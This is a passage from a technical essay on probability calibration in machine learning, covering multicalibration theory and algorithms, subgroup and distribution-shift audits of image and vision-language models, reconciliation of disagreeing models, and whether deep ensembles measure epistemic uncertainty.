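The squared error falls each time, even though one repair can undo another. If an update shifts m predictions by their average error δ, the total squared error changes from Σ(y − f)² to Σ(y − f − δ)², where y is the outcome. The reduction is

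$$2\delta \sum (y - f) - m\delta^2 = 2\delta \cdot m\delta - m\delta^2 = m\delta^2.$$

In the example, this is 100 × 0.2² = 4 per update. Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further. Since the algorithm ignores very small sets and very small gaps, each update removes at least a fixed amount of error. The total error can't go below zero, so the algorithm must stop. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of updates is at most on the order of 1/(α³λγ), where λ is the width of the bins and γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

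So multicalibration doesn't conflict with accuracy, because any violation can be corrected to improve the predictions. The two repairs above lowered the average squared error by 0.04, and all of that reduction was in grouping loss.

In practice the algorithm works from a sample and could fit accidents in it. The risk is greater than usual because each update changes which cases share a bin, so later queries to the data depend on earlier answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore have the algorithm submit a guess for each set of cases. It receives an estimate of the true frequency, with a little noise added, only if the guess is clearly off. With this precaution, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. However, halving the tolerance α requires about 45 times as much data according to their bound.

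### Which groups the guarantee covers

No imperfect model can be calibrated on every group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the cases a model gets wrong can be defined as a group. A classifier's accuracy on that group is zero, but its average confidence might be 0.9.

The same difficulty is less obvious when an auditor searches the outcomes and finds a group of borrowers who repaid more often than predicted. The model may have failed to account for something about them, or they may have been lucky. To distinguish these cases, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require that some function from a chosen class can identify the group's members without seeing the outcome, using only the input. The class might consist of all combinations of four attributes, or all small decision trees. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee.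 The functions may also use other models, for example to identify pictures on which two networks disagree.

The groups also have to be large enough to test. If five patients each have a 60% chance of cancer, four or more will have it about a third of the time, so a rate of 80% in a group that small is little evidence against a prediction of 0.6, while the same rate in a group of 500 would be overwhelming evidence.

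Because of these limits, a multicalibrated model may still not know its own ignorance. The discussion of Barber's theorem described two imaginary worlds, one with coin-toss labels and one with fixed but patternless labels. A model that always answers 0.5 is multicalibrated in both worlds for any class of simple functions, because no function in the class can pick out the positive cases. Yet the uncertainty is all chance in the first world and all ignorance in the second. Multicalibration can rule out ignorance that a function in the class could have detected, but other ignorance may remain.

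### Can ordinary training deliver it?

The repair algorithm is an extra step after training. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) gives a reason to think large networks might not need it.

The theorem replaces the list of groups with a class of auditors. An auditor c is a network with k nodes that sees both the input and the model's prediction and returns a number between −1 and 1. The model is multicalibrated with error γ if, for every such auditor,

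$$\bigl|\,E[\,c(x, f(x)) \cdot (y - f(x))\,]\,\bigr| \le \gamma.$$

An auditor could return 1 for women over 70 whose predictions are near 0.6 and 0 for everyone else. The left side would then be the average error among those women multiplied by their share of the population. With γ = 0.01, the average error can be at most 0.1 for a group that makes up 10% of the population, but the condition sets no limit for a group that makes up 1%.

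Now fix a distribution of data, an auditor size k and a number α above zero. For all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes n, the following holds. If an n-node network's expected squared loss is within ε of the lowest that any n-node network can achieve, the network is multicalibrated with respect to all k-node auditors, with error at most

$$\sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}.$$

The proof again uses violations to improve the network. If an auditor finds a violation of size γ, adding a multiple of the auditor's output to the network's prediction lowers the expected loss by at least γ². The combination is itself a network, with n + k + 2 nodes. So if a network is nearly optimal for its size but still has a violation larger than the theorem allows, adding k + 2 nodes must lower the best possible loss by more than α. The best possible loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so this can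 happen at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes.

For auditors with 1,000 nodes and α = 0.0001, at most about 10 million sizes are exceptional, and a perfectly optimised network of any other size has a multicalibration error of at most 0.01. The exceptions could include every size up to 10 million nodes, so the guarantee applies mainly to networks far larger than their auditors. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that adding a small per-node penalty to the training objective avoids the exceptional sizes.

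This is a reason to think scale could help. Once a network is so large that another thousand nodes would barely reduce the best achievable loss, no thousand-node auditor can find a large group with a large average error. This holds even if the network's predictions are far from the true probabilities, and developers don't have to specify which groups matter. The result applies to squared loss and to other proper losses, including the log loss that developers normally use.

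However, the theorem assumes that the network comes close to the lowest loss possible for its size, and it does not show that ordinary training achieves this. Błasiok and colleagues call their model "highly unrealistic" because it assumes unlimited data and computing power. They think it may be most relevant when each training example is used only once, as in most large language models, because training then minimizes the expected loss more directly. They also warn against concluding that minimizing loss is enough to ensure fairness, since the theorem's guarantee does not cover groups that can't be identified from the input and weakens as groups get smaller.

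The theorem also doesn't identify the size of auditor for which a developer's particular large network is safe, a problem that Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) raise in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*. Their method repeatedly retrains a model with its previous prediction as an additional input, and their analysis helps clarify what a model must be able to express. To get the average right within each group, it must be able to add a correction for that group. To be multicalibrated, it must also be able to restrict the correction to a narrow range of its own predictions.

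Most importantly, the theorem covers calibration only on the data distribution where the model's loss is nearly optimal. A network with the best possible loss on ordinary photographs could still be badly miscalibrated on sketches.

### What happens with real models

Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured how multicalibrated large networks are. Hansen and colleagues then ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. Their conference summary instead reports 40,000 experiments with 8 datasets and 10 models. For each dataset, they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, age over 60", each with more than 0.5% of the data. They mainly measured calibration error in the worst-calibrated group, using a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that replaces bins with smooth averaging.

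The table gives results for MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. The last column shows results for the better of two multicalibration algorithms, one of which is described above.

| Model | Error overall | Error in worst group | Worst group after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
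| Support vector machine | 0.072 | 0.186 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.047 | 0.166 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.287 | 0.104 |

The three models that were well calibrated overall also had the lowest errors in their worst groups, and repair made no statistically significant difference to them. The other three improved a lot. (The original algorithm gave 0.104 for every model, probably because its best setting used all the training data for the repair, so the model had little influence.) On three of the other tables, repair reduced the worst-group error of well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. On a set of mortgage applications, however, it reduced that error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression.

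Hansen and colleagues conclude that models that are calibrated without extra work tend to be "relatively multicalibrated" as well. But the neural network's error in its worst group was more than three times its overall error, and the repair algorithms couldn't do much better with the data available. Some of the difference is likely to be sampling noise, since MEPS has about 10,000 entries and a group with 0.5% of them would have only 50. Even so, a reader who saw only the overall error of 0.024 would think the model was much better calibrated in its worst group than it is.

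The results for larger models are less reassuring. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments on images and text. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a Vision Transformer used to detect tumours in tissue slides, from 0.09 to 0.05 for a ResNet used to classify Amazon reviews, and from 0.06 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a language model used to flag toxic comments. Isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, reduced DistilBERT's error further, to 0.032, so part of that error was ordinary miscalibration that happened to show up in the worst group.

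In these experiments, repair helped large networks more than small ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that scale automatically produces multicalibration. The evidence is weak because the image and text datasets were also larger, which gave the repair algorithms more data, and because Hansen and colleagues did not compare small and large models on the same task. Their largest model had 90 million parameters, about as many as the smallest Vision Transformers in the 2021 study of 180 models, so the experiments do not test whether models with billions of parameters are multicalibrated.

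### When the population changes

Multicalibration can also help when the test cases differ from the training cases, because a new population often contains the same groups in different proportions.

Suppose a hospital takes 90% of its scans on scanner A and 10% on scanner B. A model's predictions are on average 2 points too low on A and 18 points too high on B, so its average error is zero. At a second hospital that takes 10% of its scans on A and 90% on B, the same model's predictions are on average 16 points too high. A model calibrated on each scanner separately would be calibrated at both hospitals.

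More generally, let w(x) be how many times more common an input is in the new population than in the old one. For scans from A it is 1/9, and for scans from B it is 9. If the true probability Q(x) for each input stays the same,

$$E_{\text{new}}[\,y - f(x)\,] = E_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(y - f(x))\,].$$

The right side has the same form as an auditor's test, with w in place of c. If the class of auditors contains w divided by its largest value, then a multicalibration error of γ in the old population limits the average error in the new one to γ times that largest value. Restricting the test to one predicted value gives a statement about calibration. A single predictor, built without knowing the new population, can then perform about as well as methods that reweight the data specifically for that population, a property Kim and colleagues (2022) call universal adaptability.

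The conditions are plausible for the two hospitals but much less plausible for the shifts used to test image classifiers. ImageNet contains few drawings or tattoos, so w is enormous for most pictures in a collection of renditions, and the bound becomes useless. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. To represent w for that dataset, an auditor would need to recognise a ResNet-50's mistakes from the pictures, which is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

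A more direct approach is to treat each shifted dataset as a group and measure calibration in each one. Minderer and colleagues in effect did this by computing the ECE separately for each of their 79 test sets. A model with low ECE on every one would be roughly multicalibrated on those 79 groups. Their finding that larger models in most families had lower calibration error under severe corruption is therefore better evidence than a single average over all the images would be. It shows that errors on snow were not just offsetting errors on blur. But the groups are broad, and most are easy for anyone to recognise. Within ImageNet-R, networks were underconfident on sketches and overconfident on tattoos, so a model could score well on the whole dataset despite errors in both.

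Larger models aren't always better calibrated, even within groups this broad. Roschewitz and colleagues compared networks of different sizes trained from scratch and found that the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated on the shifted data.

Calibration in each of several populations is also evidence about what a model has learned. Suppose a model predicts a collapsed lung whenever an X-ray shows a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat one. At one hospital, 90% of X-rays with a drain show a collapsed lung. At another, where drains stay in longer after the lung has recovered, only 60% do. If the model gives 0.75 to every X-ray with a drain, it is calibrated on an equal mix of these X-rays from the two hospitals but off by 15 points at each. To be calibrated at both, it needs evidence that means the same thing in both places, such as the appearance of the lung. In *On Calibration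 and Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wald and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier calibrated in several training populations at once can't be relying on clues whose meaning changes between populations. They also found that adjusting classifiers to be calibrated across training populations improved their performance in new ones.

Large image-text models seem to use this shortcut. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several on X-rays with and without drains. All but one detected collapsed lungs better when a drain was visible, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of how well their scores pick out positive cases. All the models also appeared miscalibrated and overconfident, and three gave only probabilities close to 0.5.

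### Does size help the worst-off group?

Several recent audits compare small and large image-text models on their weakest groups. Most measure something other than calibration error, so their results need some care to interpret.

The study closest to calibration is *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026). They tested CLIP and two similar model families, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on a dataset of about 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each model returns a set of labels rather than a single answer, adding labels from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold. They chose the threshold so that the set contains the correct label for 90% of ordinary photographs.

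On sketches, the sets still contained the correct label about 86% of the time overall. But for 10% to 12% of the classes the figure was below 70%, and for the worst classes it was zero. If the true rate had been 90% in every class, almost none would have fallen below 70% by chance. Low rates in some classes remained a problem with larger models.

| Family | Accuracy on sketches, smallest model | Accuracy on sketches, largest model |
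|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48% | 61% |
| OpenCLIP | 56% | 67% |
| SigLIP | 66% | 73% |

The larger models were more accurate and needed shorter lists of labels. CLIP's average list, for example, shrank from 26.7 labels to 15.2. But the share of classes below 70% stayed between 10% and 13% across these models.

Sharma and Dutta's attempted repairs also show how hard it is to carry subgroup guarantees over to new data. Using ordinary photographs to choose a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class on photographs from about 20% to more than 50%, but did almost nothing to the share of failing classes on sketches. The thresholds that worked for photographs correlated only weakly with those needed for sketches (0.09 to 0.20). The researchers also could not predict which classes would fail from the model's accuracy or confidence on photographs. Choosing the thresholds with labelled sketches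 raised the worst class to 75%, but this requires labelled sketches for every class, and producing those is much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

A low rate for one class does not prove miscalibration. Suppose a rough drawing could be a dog with probability 0.95 or a wolf with probability 0.05. A model that assigned these probabilities would leave "wolf" off its list and so miss every wolf drawn that way. This audit groups drawings by the correct answer, whereas multicalibration requires groups that can be identified from the input. But a person can usually name the object in a clear sketch, so most of these failures probably reflect the models' limited knowledge of the classes. Sharma and Dutta found that the model was inaccurate on most of the failing classes.

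*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) covers far more models, 194 image-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, but measures only accuracy. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify the car in a picture as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The pictures are composites, so a pickup may appear on a city street next to a traffic light. The score is the accuracy in the worst of eight combinations of car, background and nearby object. In another test, CelebA, models classify people as blond or not, and accuracy is typically lowest for blond men.

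| Test | Rank correlation with model size | Average change when only size increases |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | −4.2 points |

The last column comes from 26 comparisons between models of the same family with the same training data and image resolution. These comparisons are better evidence about size than the correlations, because larger models often have better data too. On UrbanCars the results varied widely. The larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average loss of 4.2 points doesn't mean that scaling up reliably does harm, but the results don't support the idea that size helps the worst group. The amount of training data was a better predictor of worst-group performance than size, with a correlation of 0.41. Curation also seemed to matter,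 since models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones on particular kinds of question. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images. It found 375 combinations of a category and a pair of models in which the larger model did worse than a smaller one from its own family. With so many comparisons, some reversals are bound to occur by chance. The 13 categories that showed the pattern in more than one family are stronger evidence, because chance reversals would rarely occur in the same category across families.

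A model can be inaccurate on a group and still be calibrated on it, so neither of these two studies shows whether the larger models are miscalibrated on their weak groups. For example, a model that was right on only half of the misplaced pickups would be calibrated on them if its confidence matched its accuracy at every level, and so averaged 0.5. But much of the optimism about scale comes from gains in overall accuracy, and these audits show that those gains may not extend to the groups where a model most needs to recognise its mistakes.

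*FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models that read retinal images, found that models with higher AUROC tended to have lower ECE but also larger gaps between demographic groups. For six image-text models, training a simple classifier on the model's features improved AUROC in most cases but widened the gap between groups in all six. These gaps are mostly in error rates, which can differ between groups even when a model is perfectly calibrated in each. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities, one where it rains on 80% of days and one where it rains on 20%. A forecaster who predicts exactly those probabilities is calibrated in both cities, but on sunny days she will have given an 80% chance of rain in the first and only 20% in the second. So the retinal results show unequal performance, but not necessarily miscalibration within any group.

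*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) audits skin cancer models with a statistical test that searches for miscalibration across combinations of attributes such as age and sex, without a predefined list of groups. Running a similar search on small and large models from the same family, first on familiar images and then on shifted ones, would show directly whether the larger models' lower average error extends to their worst subgroups.

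## What does disagreement between equally accurate models show about a single case?

Another way to look for errors that good average calibration hides is to train a second model and find the cases where their predictions differ. Suppose half of all patients have marker A and half have marker B, independently of each other. The true probability of disease is 0.9 for patients with both markers, 0.5 for those with one and 0.1 for those with neither. The A-model uses only marker A, and the B-model uses only marker B.

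Half of the patients with marker A also have marker B, so the share of marker-A patients who are ill is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Among patients without marker A it is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. The A-model gives these two credences, which are the best possible for a model that uses marker A alone. The B-model does the same with marker B.

| Markers | True probability | A-model | B-model | Average of the two |
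|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, predict correctly for 70% of patients, and have the same Brier score, so no overall score gives a reason to prefer either one. Yet each model's predicted probability is off by 0.2 for every patient.

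A patient with only marker A gets 0.7 from one model and 0.3 from the other. Whatever the true probability is, the two errors must add up to at least 0.4, so at least one model is off by 0.2 or more. We can conclude this about a single patient without any outcome data, but we can't tell from the disagreement which model is wrong. Here both are off by 0.2, but if the true probability were 0.7, only the B-model would be wrong.

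Agreement between the models does not prove that their estimates are correct. Both models give 0.7 to a patient with both markers, whose true probability is 0.9. Two copies of the A-model would agree about every patient and still be wrong by 0.2 each time.

An error where the models disagree can imply another error where they agree. The A-model gives 0.7 to everyone with marker A, and 70% of them are ill. Only 50% of those with marker A but not marker B are ill, so the rate among those with both markers must be 90% to bring the average up to 70%.

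### Averaging calibrated models

Averaging the two equally accurate models in the example gives underconfident predictions. When the average is 0.7, 90% of the patients are ill, and when it is 0.3, only 10% are. Each model's 0.7 reflects the possibility that the marker it doesn't use is absent. When both models give 0.7, both markers are present, so that possibility is ruled out, but the average is still 0.7.

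The averaged forecast is exactly right for the patients on whom the models disagree and wrong by 0.2 for those on whom they agree. Someone who used disagreement to decide which averaged forecasts to distrust would distrust only the correct ones.

Averaging still improves the Brier score, from 0.21 for each model to 0.19. The variance between the two credences is 0.04 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, so its average equals the improvement of 0.02. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2024) shows that disagreement equals the gain from averaging for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. He also proves that an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, by an amount that depends on how much they disagree.

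For the Brier score, the amount is easy to work out. Let S be the calibrated models' average score and D their disagreement. If the averaged forecasts were the true probabilities, their expected score would be S + D, because averaging pulls credences towards the middle. Their actual score is S − D, because averaging helps. The difference is

$$(S + D) - (S - D) = 2D.$$

In the example, this is 0.23 − 0.19 = 0.04. The more two calibrated models disagree, the worse calibrated their average is by this measure, even as it becomes a better forecast.

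The same thing happens with image classifiers. Wu and Gales (2021) note in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average, since every network gives its own top answer at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its members, as ensembles usually are, must then be underconfident. They also found this underconfidence on CIFAR-100, and they recommend calibrating the ensemble's final prediction instead of each member.

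Forecasters have a similar remedy called extremizing, which *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes as moving the averaged probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. In the example, temperature scaling with T = 0.39 does this, moving 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1 and leaving 0.5 unchanged, so the recalibrated average is right for every patient. The missing information came from combining the two models. Recalibrating either one alone would have achieved nothing, since both were already calibrated.

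When the individual forecasts are overconfident, however, averaging can improve calibration, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field. Suppose the A-model and the B-model each give 0.9 when their marker is present and 0.1 when it is absent. Each is now overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.2. But their average is exactly right for every group: 0.9 for patients with both markers, 0.5 for patients with one and 0.1 for patients with neither.

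When the models are overconfident, their disagreement also predicts each model's error exactly. Each is off by 0.4 where the two disagree and correct where they agree. The calibrated versions use the same markers and rank patients in the same order, but their disagreement was unrelated to the size of either model's error. So how well disagreement tracks error depends partly on how confident the models are overall. This may be one reason deep ensembles earned a good reputation when most networks were overconfident.

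### Using disagreement to find out which model is wrong

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives a procedure called Reconcile, which uses data on outcomes to correct two models where they disagree. The user chooses ε, how far apart two credences must be to count as a disagreement, and α, the share of cases on which disagreement is tolerable.

1. Find the cases where the models differ by more than ε. Stop if these are less than a share α of all cases.
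2. Split them into the cases where one model gives the higher credence and the cases where the other does.
3. In each of the two sets, compare each model's average credence with how often the outcome occurred. Choose the set and the model for which the set's share of the population, multiplied by the squared gap, is largest.
4. Add the gap to that model's credences throughout the set. Then go back to step 1.

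The procedure works because two different averages can't both match the observed rate. If the models disagree on at least a share α of cases, one of the two sets contains at least α/2. Within that set one model is always higher by more than ε, so the averages differ by more than ε and at least one of them is ε/2 or more away from the observed rate. Correcting it lowers that model's Brier score by the size of the set times the squared gap, just as in the algorithm for multicalibration. The reduction is at least

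$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \times \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

The full version rounds each correction, which reduces this improvement by at most half. The procedure must therefore stop within 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' starting scores. When it stops, both models are at least as accurate as before, and they differ by more than ε on less than a fraction α of cases.

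In the marker example, take ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Among patients with only marker A, the A-model gives 0.7, the B-model gives 0.3 and 50% are ill. Both models are off by the same amount, so the procedure may correct either one first. Four corrections bring both models to 0.5 for patients with only marker A and for patients with only marker B. The general limit allows more than 13,000 rounds.

Both models now give 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the same as the simple average. Their Brier scores have improved from 0.21 to 0.19, and they agree about every patient. But patients with both markers still get 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the procedure can't correct this because the models never disagreed about them. Each model was calibrated at the start and is now underconfident.

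Roth and colleagues explicitly guarantee agreement, not truth. No one can determine the true probabilities from the outcomes, for the reason illustrated by the two worlds in Barber's theorem. A further model can still reveal an error that the first two share. For example, a model that used both markers would give 0.9 where the reconciled models give 0.7, and it would fit the data better. Roth and colleagues also describe a version in which a single sample of data is enough to settle challenges from a very large number of models.

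An alternative method, Merge, by Garg and colleagues, groups cases by the pair of credences the two models give them. Patients given 0.7 by both models would form one group, and because 90% of them are ill, their new credence would be 0.9. In this example, merging recovers the true probability for every patient, including those on whom the models agreed.

The two methods need different amounts of data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the requirements grow as follows.

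| Task | Data needed grows as | With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one average within ε, in a group with a share α of cases | 1/(αε²) | 2,000 |
| Reconcile | 1/(α³ε²) | 800,000 |
| Merge | 1/(αε⁴) | 200,000 |

Reconcile needs less data than Merge when ε is small compared with α. The amount of data each needs does not depend on how complex the models are, which is why Roth and colleagues consider Reconcile's requirement modest. However, the data must not have been used to train either model.

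If two equally accurate models disagree widely and by large amounts, at least one of them can therefore be improved. People often report such pairs, which Roth and colleagues attribute to searching only one type of model. The A-model is the best model that uses only marker A, but the corrected A-model is better because it also uses the B-model's output, which carries information from marker B.

Roth and colleagues consider a person, whom they call Kasey, on whom the reconciled models still disagree. They make no claim about Kasey's true probability, but they note that because there are few such people, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever credence is more favourable to them. This is a sensible policy for cases where the models disagree, though it does not help a patient about whom both models make the same mistake.

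### Reconcile in practice

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the first practical tests in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They used five tabular datasets about people to predict outcomes such as income, credit risk and whether a defendant will reoffend. They built pairs of models whose Brier scores (or squared errors, for one dataset) were within 0.05 of each other but whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. In some pairs the models were of different types, in others they were trained on different people, and in others they used different features, like the A-model and the B-model.

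In 4,517 runs, the procedure always finished within seven rounds, while the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800. Disagreement on new data fell to zero in nearly every case, and accuracy generally improved.

Behzad and colleagues also used Reconcile to combine more than two models. They reconciled two, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third model, and so on. The final model had a squared error 0.032 lower than a majority vote and 0.012 lower than picking a model at random. They compared it with averaging only for predicting a continuous quantity, and there averaging beat it by 0.130. They suggest that corrections to continuous predictions may sometimes overshoot. The error also depended on the order of the models. On the income data, it was 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another.

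Reconcile did better than voting or averaging when some of the models were bad. Behzad and colleagues replaced the models in a collection with random predictors, one at a time. Two or three replacements ruined a majority vote, but sequential reconciliation gave better predictions until no real model was left. In another test, they randomized one model's predictions for a racial minority. Reconciling it with a sound model brought its accuracy on that group almost up to the sound model's level.

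They also point out that Reconcile never changes a prediction on which the models agreed at the start, so all the improvement comes from predictions on which they disagreed. Complete agreement afterward is therefore no sign that the remaining credences are right, and in the marker example half of them are wrong.

### Does an ensemble contain information that one network lacks?

Reconcile needs outcomes to decide which model to correct. Users of deep ensembles often treat disagreement between the members as a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty, without using outcomes. They reason that training on the same data forces the members to agree on familiar inputs but constrains them less on unfamiliar ones, so their predictions should diverge where they are ignorant.

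In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) ran the main test of this idea. They trained ensembles of five networks that shared the same design, using ten designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three on ImageNet. For shifted test data, they used ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and similar sets for CIFAR-10, including one with pictures from another source.

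They measured a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. This is zero when all the probability is on one label and rises as the probability spreads across labels. The arithmetic is the same as for the bent coin, so an ensemble's uncertainty is its members' average uncertainty plus the variance between their predictions.

For a patient with only marker A, this gives 0.50 = 0.08 + 0.42, and for a patient with both markers, 0.42 = 0 + 0.42. Researchers often interpret the first term, the variance, as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric.

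Like earlier researchers, Abe and colleagues found that the members' predictions varied more on shifted pictures. But individual members were also less certain on those pictures, so the team compared familiar and shifted pictures on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If unfamiliarity itself increased disagreement, the members should still have disagreed more on the shifted pictures. Their disagreement was almost exactly the same on both, and across all the ensembles the difference was only a few percentage points, not statistically significant, or both.

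Disagreement can rise overall without rising at any given level of uncertainty. Suppose the variance is 0.02 on pictures that are easy for the members and 0.10 on hard ones, whether or not the pictures are familiar. If 20% of the familiar pictures and 50% of the shifted ones are hard, the average variance is 0.036 on the familiar set and 0.060 on the shifted set. The average rises by two thirds only because the shifted set has more hard pictures, which a single network's uncertainty would already have shown.

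The test could have come out differently, since Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible model by how well it fits the data, does produce more variance on unfamiliar inputs even after a similar adjustment. They urge caution in using ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not true samples from a Bayesian's beliefs.

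### Comparing an ensemble with one larger network

Even if disagreement doesn't respond separately to unfamiliar pictures, it can measure how much an ensemble helps. Under the Brier score, the variance between members' predictions on a picture equals the amount by which the ensemble beats their average score on it. Abe and colleagues therefore asked whether a larger network improves on the same pictures as an ensemble does.

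Researchers compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single network of similar design that was four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected pictures of the same classes. For each picture, the researchers calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new pictures. An ensemble of an older design, VGG-11, gave a similar result.

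Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because both improvements start from the same small network, and any better model has a lot of room to improve where that network was badly wrong. The comparison with controls therefore matters more than the correlation itself. The ensemble's improvements resembled the wide network's about as closely as those of two equally good ensembles, or two equally good single networks, would resemble each other.

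Abe and colleagues also checked whether ensembles handle shift unusually well. Among 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, performance on familiar data largely predicted performance on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same trend for accuracy, log loss and the Brier score. The researchers couldn't run this check with ECE, because a single network's ECE on familiar data was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted data. They used a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and found that ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks that were equally well calibrated on familiar data. These conclusions also held for ensembles that mixed different network designs.

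The more favourable reading of these results is that disagreement between small networks did mark a kind of ignorance, and the larger network has learned what the ensemble contained. The other reading is that disagreement was never a separate signal of ignorance, because it rises where the members are individually unsure, and their own probabilities already show that.

The correlation between the improvements fits both readings. The comparison at equal levels of uncertainty favours the second, at least for the claim that disagreement detects unfamiliar data. That comparison does not show that disagreement is useless for telling one case from another.

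In the marker example, every credence is 0.7 or 0.3, so the models' individual uncertainty is the same for every patient. Yet disagreement between the models separates patients with a true probability of 0.5 from those with 0.9 or 0.1. At a second hospital with the same mix of markers, but where the markers are unrelated to the disease, the models would disagree exactly as often and be far less accurate. Disagreement would completely fail to detect this shift, as in Abe and colleagues' test, even though it is informative about individual patients at the first hospital.

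The A-model and the B-model use different information, whereas the members of a deep ensemble all receive the same picture, so the example favors ensembles. Experiments are needed to determine how much extra information real ensemble members contain about a single picture.

### Later evidence for and against

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) added theoretical support, but it is not an independent check, because Cunningham and Pleiss had also worked on the 2022 study. The paper analyses random-feature models, which are like networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. These models predict a number instead of a label, and they have more features than training examples, so they can fit the training data perfectly.

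Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as a single model with infinitely many features. Let h(x) be one finite model's prediction and h∞(x) the infinite model's. Since h∞(x) is also the average of the finite models' predictions, the variance between them is

$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = E\bigl[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\bigr].$$

Disagreement therefore measures how far a finite model's prediction is, on average, from that of a model with unlimited capacity. This matches the finding that ensembles and larger networks improve on the same pictures. Disagreement does not measure how far the unlimited model's prediction is from the truth, because the formula has no term for that distance.

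In the special case of Gaussian (bell-curve) features, the variance is also proportional to a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty, so the usual interpretation of disagreement can be correct. For features more like those of real networks, Dern and colleagues found that the two quantities could differ substantially. They also trained ordinary neural networks on house prices and found that ensembles did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. Still, random-feature models are only a rough guide to deep image classifiers.

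Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable account. They start from the bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data collected. They randomly reweight the training examples, retrain the model, and repeat this many times. They prove that, under certain assumptions, disagreement among the retrained models approaches the correct Bayesian value for epistemic uncertainty as the data grow.

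Retrained networks differ in how their data are reweighted and in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of training. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. Jain and Bates measured how much of the bootstrap's disagreement the ensemble misses as a result.

| Task | Part due to data, relative to part due to seeds | Ensemble disagreement, relative to part due to seeds | Rank correlation between ensemble and seed part |
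|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

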